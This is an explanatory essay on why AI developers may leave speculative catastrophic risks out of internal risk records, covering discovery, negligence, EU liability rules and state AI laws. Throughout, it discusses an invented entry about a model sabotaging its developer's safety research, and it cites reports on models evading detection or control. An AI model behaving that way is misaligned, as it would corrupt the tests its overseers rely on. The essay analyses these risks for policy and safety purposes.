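# Incentives against recording speculative catastrophic risks in AI companies' risk records

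## What an AI risk record is and who can demand to read it

Companies that develop advanced AI models keep internal documents on how those models might cause harm. Some keep a table of risks, others a log of hazards or a long written assessment, and a large developer may keep all three. The term *risk record* covers any of them.

Much of a risk record covers ordinary risks for which the company has direct evidence, such as a transcript of a user talking a model into explaining how to break into a server. A speculative risk is a possible harm whose mechanism or likelihood nobody can yet support with direct evidence. Some speculative risks are catastrophic, meaning that they involve mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI (each law that uses the word sets its own threshold). Writing such a risk down lets colleagues examine it and assign someone to deal with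 it. It also creates a document that a court, a regulator, an investor or a reporter may one day read, and a company that foresees those readers has a reason to leave the entry out. One view is that companies should leave such entries out. Another is that the law should require them and let courts see them. A compromise would have companies write the entries but stop courts from using them against the companies.

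### The fields of an entry

The most common format is the risk register. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a compact table with one row for each risk. The guidance recommends supporting each row with a longer "risk detail record", which contains the history of the risk, the full analysis and the names of the people accountable. An opposing lawyer would most want the detail record, because it contains the reasoning.

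*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts the risk register for AI developers. It proposes that each entry name an owner, give the level of risk before and after safeguards, and set out an action plan with deadlines and resources. It also ties each risk to measurements. In a hypothetical example, once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that establishing such numerical links "remains challenging".

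Hazard logs come from military and industrial engineering. NDIA, the US defence industry's trade association, lists what a log must contain at minimum under the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E: the hazard, the mishaps it could lead to, risk codes at several stages, the safeguards considered and chosen, the current status, proof that the safeguards worked, and a record of who accepted the remaining risk. Both the contractor and the government have access to the log. *Hazard Tracking System*, an AcqNotes reference page on defence procurement, gives one purpose as "closed-loop tracking", which means following each decision through to its result.

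A safety assessment is a written argument, sometimes over a hundred pages long, that a model is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the logic these arguments borrow from older industries. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide to tolerate it.

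The formats differ in length and tone, but an entry in any of them has roughly the same fields: hazard, cause, likelihood, severity, owner, action and status.

### A speculative risk in the form

The entry below is invented, as an illustration. No company wrote it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model undermines the company's own safety research |
| Cause | The model writes a growing share of the research code; mechanism unproven |
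| Likelihood | Not estimable |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Owner | Head of safety research |
| Action | Rerun key experiments with independently written code |
| Status | Open |

The worry is that a company tests its models for dangerous behaviour with software that the models helped to write. If that software is subtly wrong, the tests find no dangerous behaviour, and the company releases or relies on a system that it would otherwise have held back.

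Part of the cause field is easy to fill. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that regulators increasingly look for the source of a risk in a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do). The company knows how well the model codes and which systems it can access, but it does not know whether the model has any tendency to distort research. The closest real parallel to the invented entry, the sabotage section in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), allows for a model that persistently pursues dangerous goals, one that does so only in some situations, and one that makes innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. An engineer would investigate each of these possibilities differently, so the entry should distinguish between them.

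Likelihood is even harder to estimate. Quinn and colleagues list techniques for doing so, from counting earlier events to simulating thousands of possible outcomes, but there are no earlier catastrophes of this sort to count, and a simulation needs probabilities as its input. Scoring systems also need a likelihood estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's method, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would produce that range, the invented entry gets a 4 for severity. It probably gets a 4 for observability too, since Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that sabotage of safety research could compound over time and be difficult to detect. The entry then scores 64 and tops the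 list if somebody guesses 4 for likelihood, but scores 16 and falls well down the list if they guess 1.

In practice, companies describe these risks in words rather than numbers. In February, Anthropic rated its sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". It was more specific about severity, saying that it was prioritising versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It also said that harm is very unlikely if people closely review everything a model does, but "highly plausible" if models carry out major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) sorted its evidence by how much reassurance it gave, and found strong reassurance about harms that require evading detection reliably for a long time, but less about one-off actions. So even when a risk is "not estimable", a company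 can still record what would make it larger and what evidence would change the company's mind.

Verbal ratings leave a lot of room for argument, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating when it reviewed a companion report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. But it found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk "very low", and concluded that the analysis did not adequately support that rating. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case on misalignment into numbered claims, but the grades are still phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

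After a disaster, a jury could read the entry "likelihood not estimable, severity catastrophic, status open" as proof that the company knew of the danger, even though an engineer can read it as an honest description of a research problem.

### Plaintiffs, and what they would use the entry for

People who sue a company in the United States get its documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. They can ask for everything about a subject without knowing that a particular document exists. The company must then search its files and produce what it finds, unless attorney–client privilege or a similar protection applies. The judge can narrow requests that are out of proportion to the case.

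Such a search would turn up more than registers. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* advise companies to assume that employees' prompts to AI tools, and the answers, are discoverable business records unless they arise in a channel that the legal department controls. An engineer who asks a chatbot to summarise the invented entry creates a second record of it. Cox and Dabdoub also describe a December 2025 ruling in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which the court held that a party using an AI-driven investigation as evidence must produce the failed attempts along with the successful ones. By the same reasoning, a developer that showed a jury its reassuring safety tests could probably expect to be asked for the others.

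Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting material relevant to the dispute, usually by sending staff an instruction called a legal hold. If it destroys electronic files to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the files were damaging. This duty to preserve documents does not require anyone to write them.

What a plaintiff usually wants to prove with the documents is negligence. That means showing that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken against a foreseeable danger, and that this failure caused the injury. Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one, because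 a receiver cost so little beside the cargo lost. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the comparison into a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that rerunning the safety experiments costs $2 million and would remove the danger, and that the loss would be $100 billion (both sums are made up). The company ought to pay for the rerun whenever *P* is above 1 in 50,000. Nobody can say whether *P* is that high for the invented entry, and a jury would know no more than the engineer did. Juries generally hear a looser instruction about reasonable care, but they would still lack the same evidence. The entry would show only that the company foresaw the danger. The plaintiff would still have to show that the model corrupted the research and that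 this caused the injury.

### Regulators, shareholders and reporters

A regulator investigating a company can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents that a court will enforce. Some laws also require companies to report without being asked. Delaney and colleagues point to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models with nearly identical text. Both call for regular reports, by default every three months, on catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, and the invented entry describes such a risk. SB 53's separate deadlines for reporting safety incidents would not apply to it, because nothing has happened yet. In the European Union, as Kierans and colleagues read the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can request internal documentation on the most capable models. Injured people there are in a weaker position, because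 in 2025 the EU dropped a proposed directive that would have given them access to documents about high-risk systems.

Shareholders can inspect certain company documents by making a books-and-records demand under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which governs a large share of big American companies. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Since amendments in 2025, the right has mostly covered formal documents, including board minutes and the material that directors received. It would not normally cover an engineer's hazard log. But if the head of safety research took the invented entry to the board, shareholders could demand to see it, which is awkward for a company that wants its directors to hear about such risks.

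Reporters can't compel disclosure, so they depend on leaks from employees, exhibits made public in lawsuits, and what companies choose to publish. Even voluntary disclosures can lead to uncomfortable coverage. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for a large body of contractor conversations, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) made the disclosure its headline.

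Outside reviewers read some records by agreement, on terms the company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

### Three kinds of silence

When people complain that a company "kept quiet" about a risk, they may mean that it didn't investigate the risk, that it investigated but wrote nothing down, or that it wrote the risk down but didn't publish the record.

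A company that never investigates has no findings to hand over. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where the oversight system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. A company may also fail to look through simple inattention. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that the earliest of several incidents during model testing happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic already had the transcripts but did not start reviewing them for such incidents until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Ignorance is an imperfect defence in court, since negligence also depends on what a company should have known.

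Investigating a risk without writing anything down offers less legal protection than it seems to, because the people involved can be questioned under oath during discovery, and research on software leaves behind code, test results and chat messages. The harm to safety work is more certain. Nobody is responsible for an unwritten risk or checks that the promised action was taken, and once the people who discussed it leave, nobody at the company knows about it.

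Internal registers are normally unpublished, and there can be good reasons for this. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers put their defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since those insiders could use a public version as a guide. Anthropic redacted the title and contents of an appendix to its February report, and METR saw non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research. Keeping a document unpublished hides it from competitors and the press but does not prevent legal discovery.

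When a risk appears in no public document, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company filed it confidentially, discussed it without recording it, or never thought of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that, without access to a developer's internal models and systems, it can be hard to check a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose.

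## The case for keeping speculative risks out of the record

Corporate defense lawyers have worried for decades about documents that employees write with good intentions. *Safe Communication* (2016), a guide for businesses from the legal information website FindLaw, gives a typical example. An engineer notices a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor. The supervisor can then address the flaw, but if somebody is hurt, a plaintiff can use the email to show that the company had notice of the problem. FindLaw advises companies to steer such conversations towards phone calls and meetings, keep recipient lists short, and train staff to write accurately and avoid the word "liability". It also advises them to deal immediately with any problem that a "bad" document raises.

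Law firms still offer this advice. Greenberg Traurig's *Careful Communications* (2023) is a training course on avoiding the "smoking gun", and Willkie's *Practical Tips to Minimize Discovery Risks When Using AI Tools* (2026) extends the warning to chatbots. Willkie's example is *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant used Claude to organise his defence and gave it some of his lawyers' advice. The judge held that the exchanges were not privileged. Cox and Dabdoub explain that this was partly because users agree to a privacy policy under which their inputs are not confidential.

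In its most careful form, the argument is for full records without speculation. In *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance* (2012), Maskin, a product-liability defence lawyer, advises staff to record facts thoroughly and soberly, but to leave out opinions beyond their expertise and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Maskin warns that a thin file can itself look like wrongdoing, and that it deprives the company of documents that would explain its decisions. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, describes a supply dispute in which one side had emailed summaries of the important calls, while the other had very little on paper and had lost many of the employees who might have remembered the calls. When somebody raises a safety concern, Maskin wants a supervisor to "close the loop" by adding a document showing that the company considered the concern and dealt with it.

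In practice, these rules would exclude most speculative risks, even though they sound neutral. Nobody has complete facts about whether a model might sabotage research, and probably nobody has the expertise to offer more than an opinion. Nor can a supervisor resolve a danger whose mechanism the company does not understand. The hypothetical register entry about a model that undermines safety research could therefore stay open for years, and open entries are among the most damaging in a lawsuit.

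Defence lawyers fear most that jurors will mistake a guess for knowledge. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer records 200 speculative risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 18%. If one does, the trial will focus on that entry, which will look like an accurate prediction. The other 199 entries would show how little the company really knew, but a defence lawyer may hesitate to show jurors that the company had listed so many other possible catastrophes.

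Hindsight also distorts how jurors apply the negligence formula. They are supposed to judge the probability of harm as it looked beforehand, but a juror who has heard weeks of testimony about the disaster will find it hard to believe the probability was ever below a threshold such as 1 in 50,000.

Even a harmless remark costs money to explain in a lawsuit. *The 6D effect*, a forum post, urges employees of risky companies to put their warnings in writing. One commenter on the post imagines a company that could spend millions on lawyers to prove a remark innocent, but pays the plaintiff $250,000 to settle instead. Another recalls an email thread of wild speculation at work. Someone from the legal department warned everyone on it about discovery and asked them to follow the communication policy if they had direct knowledge of a genuine problem. That instruction is reasonable for most products,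 but it doesn't cover speculative risks, because nobody has direct knowledge of them.

A written remark can also push a company into precautions that do no good. A commenter who works as an engineer on train systems says that horns used to let drivers choose a volume below the legal minimum, which disturbed people living near the track less. After someone pointed this out in an email, new trains got louder horns, which the engineer believes save no lives. These are anonymous anecdotes, so they show how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

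There is also a safety argument for a short list. A committee that reviews 10 measured hazards in a two-hour meeting can give each one 12 minutes. If it adds 190 speculative risks, each item gets 36 seconds, and a scoring system may rank some of the speculative risks above hazards the company has already seen. But a company could avoid most of these problems by keeping speculative risks on a separate list with a separate reviewer, so the argument supports sorting the entries more than it supports leaving some out.

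### How one entry changes a lawsuit

ACC Docket's *Did We Say That?* describes company training that teaches employees the parts of a plaintiff's claim and how careless writing could help prove them. The invented entry would be a useful example in such training, for a case in which the model did corrupt the company's safety research, the company released a dangerous system as a result, and the system injured people.

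Plaintiffs must show that the harm was foreseeable. If the company recorded the risk, they can quote its entry instead of relying on expert witnesses and published papers to establish what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. US courts generally ask whether the broad kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A loosely worded entry can therefore cover a wide range of accidents, and adding "mechanism unproven" helps the company less than an engineer might expect.

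The plaintiffs must then show a breach, meaning that the company took too little care. The action field lists a precaution (rerunning key experiments), and the status field shows that the company had not finished it. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company has identified a precaution whose burden a court can estimate and has called the loss catastrophic, so only the probability is left to dispute.

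Claims about defective design work in a similar way. The US test, which an English judge quotes in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), is whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the "foreseeable risks of harm". Plaintiffs can easily point to a safeguard that the company considered and dropped as that alternative. Maskin cites a Florida case, *Bowden v. Spalding & Evenflo*, in which the plaintiffs used documents from Sears engineers who had recommended changes to a baby exerciser, and the jury awarded $7.54 million. But those engineers had proposed specific changes to an existing product, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a guess.

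If the company reran the experiments and found nothing wrong, the entry would help its defence by showing that the company took even a remote danger seriously.

Punitive damages require something worse than carelessness, and the rules vary by state. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. To show conscious disregard, the plaintiff has to prove that somebody knew about the danger. This is normally difficult because the lawyers have to reconstruct what people were thinking, but a dated entry in the risk record with a named owner saves them much of that work. A corporation in California also has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" was involved, and a head of safety research might well count as a managing agent.

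A company can reasonably argue that courts in California have looked for awareness of *probable* danger, and that a risk whose likelihood nobody could estimate falls short of that. Jurors may not observe this distinction, however, and some verdicts against car makers and experiments on mock juries give defence lawyers reason to worry.

Most lawsuits never reach a jury, but an entry in the risk record still affects the price of a settlement. Cox and Dabdoub note that fights over documents cause delay, raise questions about credibility and force awkward conversations in the boardroom, and that these problems weaken a company's bargaining position even if it eventually wins.

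Leaving the entry out does not fully protect the company, since employees can still testify. A commenter on *The 6D effect* points out that if the company objects that no email supports an engineer's story, the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury the policy that discouraged such emails. The policy may then look worse than the missing email would have. General Motors' list of words for staff to avoid is a well-known example of such a policy embarrassing a company.

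### The defence that nobody could have known

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it through the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. Compensation covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely economic loss, so an AI-triggered market crash would fall outside the directive.

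This claim does not require proof of what the company knew. Knowledge matters mainly for the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period can extend beyond the release date for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that serves a model from its own computers might therefore lose the defence because of research that appeared after the launch.

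On the wording alone, an internal entry does not defeat the defence. Under the directive's recitals, the test is the most advanced knowledge *accessible*, not what the particular company knew. The European Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 directive the same way in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court in that case, went further and argued that a risk is no longer unforeseeable once even one isolated expert opinion holds that the product may be dangerous.

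It is less clear whether a company's private research counts as accessible knowledge. The judge in the *National Blood Authority* case, in a passage reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, suggested that unpublished work kept inside one company's laboratory might not count, but did not have to decide the point. Taken literally, the suggestion would let a company argue that the world did not know of a defect its own staff had recorded. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that argument, and the record would at least be good evidence that the defect could be discovered.

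The outcome of that case is unfavourable to companies that hope to rely on uncertainty. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood and blood products. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that the defence failed because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the defect in an individual product. By analogy, a developer that knows models in general might sabotage research could not plead that no test would have caught this particular model doing it. Anthropic published its own account of that general risk in February 2026, so a developer that leaves it out of the register has probably lost the defence anyway. Omitting a risk can protect the defence only where the company alone has thought of the danger, and outsiders are least able to replace those entries. National governments may also keep existing rules that abolish the defence, or introduce new ones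 for particular categories of product.

The directive also gives claimants better access to documents than they would otherwise have in much of Europe. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and legal privilege. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company may even have to compile evidence it already holds into a new document, so it cannot fully avoid disclosure by not keeping an organized register. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity.

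For these reasons, leaving risks out of the record helps a developer less in Europe than in the United States. Listing every risk does not protect the developer either, since the recitals rule out escaping liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". But one provision gives developers a reason to record possible changes in advance. A substantial modification to a product starts a new ten-year period of liability. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, a change in what the product does counts as substantial only if it also affects the hazard and was not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment. A developer that recorded in advance how its model's performance might change could avoid starting a new liability period.

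### What the entry costs the company

A simple model shows how these incentives combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance of the harm and *L* the compensation the company would have to pay. Without the entry, the company expects to pay *pL*. If it writes the entry and acts on it, it removes a share *e* of the risk. But if the harm happens anyway, there is a chance *d* that a jury sees the entry and awards extra damages *K*. Writing and acting also have other costs *R*, such as staff time, experiments and legal review. The company now expects to pay *p*(1 − *e*)(*L* + *dK*) + *R*. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that writing pays only if:

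*pLe* > *p*(1 − *e*)*dK* + *R*

For example, a company might face a 1% chance (*p*) of a catastrophe that would cost it $1 billion in compensation (*L*). If recording the risk cut that chance by a tenth (*e* = 10%), the company would gain $1 million on average. But if the catastrophe still happened, there might be a 50% chance (*d*) that the record led to $500 million in extra damages (*K*). That amount is not excessive, since the US Supreme Court has generally allowed punitive damages of several times the compensation. The expected extra damages would be $2.25 million, and recording the risk might add $2 million in other costs (*R*), so the company would be $3.25 million better off if nobody wrote anything. Recording the risk would benefit the company financially only if it removed more than 36% of the risk, which would be difficult when the risk is still a research problem.

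The more likely the company thinks the accident is, the stronger its financial reason to leave the risk out of the record. For every accident that would otherwise have happened, cutting the risk by a tenth saves $100 million with these figures, but the entry adds an expected $225 million in damages.

The calculation is very different for society. If the accident would cost society $100 billion, reducing a 1% risk of it by a tenth is worth $100 million. The extra damages are not a cost to society, because they move money from the company to the plaintiffs. The real cost is at most the $2 million for staff, experiments and lawyers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the FindLaw guidance as an example of this "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger.

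The gap exists largely because the company pays only $1 billion of a $100 billion loss. Some victims cannot sue, and others cannot prove what caused their injuries. If the company had to pay for the whole loss, its own gain from the entry would also be $100 million, so it would write the entry.

The model assumes that nobody reduces the risk unless someone records it. It also leaves out some considerations that favour recording. A missing record can count against the company, as Maskin warns, and *K* may not be a fixed penalty, because a company that acted sensibly on the entry might pay less than one with no record. But even if *K* were zero, the company in this example would still spend $2 million to gain $1 million.

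### When the company cannot pay

A real catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose that the company's assets are worth $1 billion and that compensation alone would take all of them. The jury can add $500 million in punitive damages, but nobody can collect the money. *K* drops out of the calculation, and with it the whole of the litigation penalty for having predicted the catastrophe. (The EU directive allows national compensation schemes to pay victims when the liable company is insolvent, which helps the victims but doesn't alter the company's incentive.)

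A richer company has more to lose. If it had $20 billion in assets and expected to lose them all if a catastrophe happened, reducing the risk by a tenth would be worth $20 million to it, easily more than the cost of recording the risk. So fear of a lawsuit over a catastrophe cannot by itself explain why such a company would avoid recording the risk.

Smaller accidents can better explain why a company would keep speculative risks out of its record. Suppose a coding agent wipes a customer's records through an ordinary blunder. In discovery, the customer's lawyers find an entry in the company's risk record about a model that undermines safety research, and they tell the jury that the company had long suspected its models of working against people. The judge might exclude the entry because the accident had nothing to do with sabotage, but the company would have to pay lawyers to argue the point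 and could lose. If there is a 10% chance of such an accident, a 50% chance that the jury sees the entry, and $30 million in extra damages when it does, the expected cost is $1.5 million. The company can afford to pay these damages, so the threat of them gives it a real incentive to leave the entry out.

| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | Gain from lower risk | Extra damages | Other costs | Net result of writing |
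|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay in full | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | −3.25 |
| Compensation takes all its assets | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| The same company, with smaller accidents | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | −2.50 |

In the last row, the whole litigation penalty comes from an accident that the entry did not describe. Rerunning the safety experiments would not have prevented that accident, so the company gets no reduction in accident risk to offset the penalty. Careful wording might help a little. An entry that specifies which research code the model writes, and how a fault there could hide a dangerous result, is harder to connect with a customer's deleted records than one that describes a model "undermining" its makers.

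## The case for requiring the record and leaving it open to courts

Some AI safety researchers want employees to send the kind of email warning that defence lawyers dread. In the 2023 forum post *The 6D effect*, AI researcher Stephen Casper argued that a single written warning can make a company more careful, because managers know that a court may later read it. The company can no longer plausibly claim that nobody knew of the danger. If it ignores the warning and somebody gets hurt, it will look far worse than a company that never thought of the problem, so its lawyers have a reason to press for a fix, or at least an investigation. Casper calls this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers", hence the post's title. He also wants frontier AI developers to adopt a policy of documenting all discussions of risk.

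The cost model used earlier, with the same invented figures, shows when this would work. Once a warning exists, the company can only choose between acting on it and ignoring it. Let *K₁* be the extra damages a jury awards if the company ignored the warning, and *K₂* the extra damages if it acted but the accident happened anyway. Treat *R* as the cost of acting. The company acts if:

*p*(*L* + *dK₁*) − *p*(1 − *e*)(*L* + *dK₂*) > *R*

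Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, and rerunning its experiments would cost $2 million and cut that risk by a tenth. If the loss occurs, there is a 50% chance that the jury sees the entry and awards extra damages. If those damages are $500 million whether or not the company acted, rerunning the experiments saves an expected $1.25 million, which is less than it costs, so the company does nothing. If ignoring the warning doubles the extra damages to $1 billion, the expected saving is $3.75 million and the company reruns the experiments. The 6D effect therefore depends on juries punishing an ignored warning much more harshly than one the company tried to address. That is plausible, since punitive damages exist to punish conscious disregard.

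With these figures, the company is $3.25 million better off if nobody writes anything down, so the warning has to come from an employee, who does not pay the damages.

In each of Casper's court cases, the warnings were about an identified physical hazard, not a speculative risk. The cases concern the Ford Pinto's fuel system, the Grenfell Tower fire in London (where, by Casper's account, the managing company had ignored numerous fire safety warnings) and the "forever chemicals" made by 3M and others. The 3M case is also a poor example of liability, because a federal appeals court ordered its dismissal in November 2023 after finding that the plaintiff could not show whose chemicals were in his blood.

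### Objections to the 6D effect

Some readers of the post thought that written warnings make companies too careful. The train engineer who blamed an email for louder horns made a similar complaint about Positive Train Control, a system that can stop a train automatically. By the engineer's rough reckoning, it cost US railways at least a billion dollars and may save one life a year. US transport officials value a life saved at about $13 million, so 30 years of operation would return only about $400 million, and Learned Hand's formula would excuse a railway that declined to pay. But no railway wants to show a jury an email that says one life isn't worth the money. (Congress ordered the system in 2008 after a fatal collision, so fear of such emails can't be the whole explanation.)

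When nobody knows what precaution would work, a company that receives a speculative warning is more likely to overspend on paperwork than on precautions. One commenter says a sensible defendant would admit that the engineer gave the warning, then show that the company asked other engineers, who disagreed. For the invented entry about a model that undermines safety research, a reassuring second opinion would be easy to get, because nobody has strong evidence either way. A written warning might therefore lead to another document more reliably than to a precaution, but somebody would still have had to consider the question.

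A stronger objection is the cost of defending harmless remarks, which grows as companies speculate more. Another commenter points out that a guess adds to a company's legal costs if it fits any later lawsuit, whether or not the suit has merit. The same commenter suspects that companies fear lawsuits more than judgments and settlements justify, but has no figures to support this.

The longest argument under the post is about whether anyone needs to write the warning down. An employee willing to help a plaintiff could testify to having told the chief executive. Sceptics reply that managers will say they don't recall the conversation, or that the problem sounded minor, and that a dated email is much harder to dispute. A private diary might be a compromise. But testimony becomes useful only after the accident, so it gives colleagues nothing to examine beforehand. Since the catastrophe could be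 years away, the witness may also have moved on or forgotten the details by then.

### Making the record compulsory

In 2025 Casper and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for legislators. They expect companies to suppress records of danger unless the law requires such records, and they warn that voluntary disclosure tends to show a company at its best. Of their 15 proposed rules, nine would require developers to document things like internal risk assessments, plans for reducing risks to society, or procedures for shutting a model down. Another would give regulators full access to the documents and the public redacted versions. Courts could also compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers, which would embarrass a company that had documented less than its rivals.

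Their main argument applies especially well to speculative risks. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. Weak evidence of a danger can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule would produce the missing evidence. They cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful flights made it easier to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. A developer whose models have never sabotaged anything is in a similar position. Its clean history is some evidence of safety, but little evidence that a more capable model with wider permissions would be safe.

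Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that paperwork is a burden. They reply that it is a far lighter burden than a ban and that the leading developers have already promised much of it. The second is that the records will lead to stricter regulation or more liability. They accept that this could happen, but argue that a democratic society should not be protected from information about the products it uses.

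They do not fully answer the defence lawyers' worry that jurors will mistake a guess for knowledge, but a universal requirement would help. An entry looks like a confession partly because few companies have one. If every developer has to write about sabotage, a plaintiff can't present the entry as a sign of unusual guilt, and a defendant without one will have to explain why it is missing. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed had a rule requiring courts to make such comparisons, although American juries in negligence cases can already consider what other companies do.

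A universal requirement also encourages boilerplate. If every developer files the same cautious paragraph, readers learn nothing by comparing the records. Casper and colleagues rely on outside scrutiny to stop the documents becoming perfunctory, but that works only if readers can tell a serious analysis from an empty one. They can feasibly do so for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, but it is much harder for a risk that the company's own researchers don't understand.

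### What four states require

Four US states have since passed relevant laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, adds an outside audit. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or S.B. 5, is mostly about other subjects but has a section on frontier developers. All four apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of their duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

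| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut S.B. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | October 2026; reporting channel by January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | None |
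| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Employees' anonymous reports go to directors | Quarterly | No such rule | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 |

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

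The invented entry might fail several parts of this definition. One is "foreseeable", which none of the three legislatures defined. If it means that a reasonable person could imagine the harm, the entry qualifies, since someone at the company imagined it. If it requires some evidence that the harm could happen, the entry may fall outside the law because it says "mechanism unproven".

"Material" is just as open to interpretation. A company could read it as "likely enough to matter" and leave out any risk whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Securities lawyers instead weigh how likely an event is against how large it would be. Few people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion loss likely, but the expected loss is $10 million a year, which a board would normally want to hear about. The securities lawyers' reading suits a law about catastrophes better, because the other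 would exclude most catastrophes until shortly before they happened.

Whether an entry qualifies also depends on the cause of the harm. A model that deliberately corrupted safety tests would probably count as evading its developer's control, but one that made an innocent coding mistake would not, even if the mistake led the company to release a dangerous system. In that case, the entry would qualify only if the released system then caused one of the listed kinds of incident. The risk is speculative because the company doesn't know which of these cases it faces.

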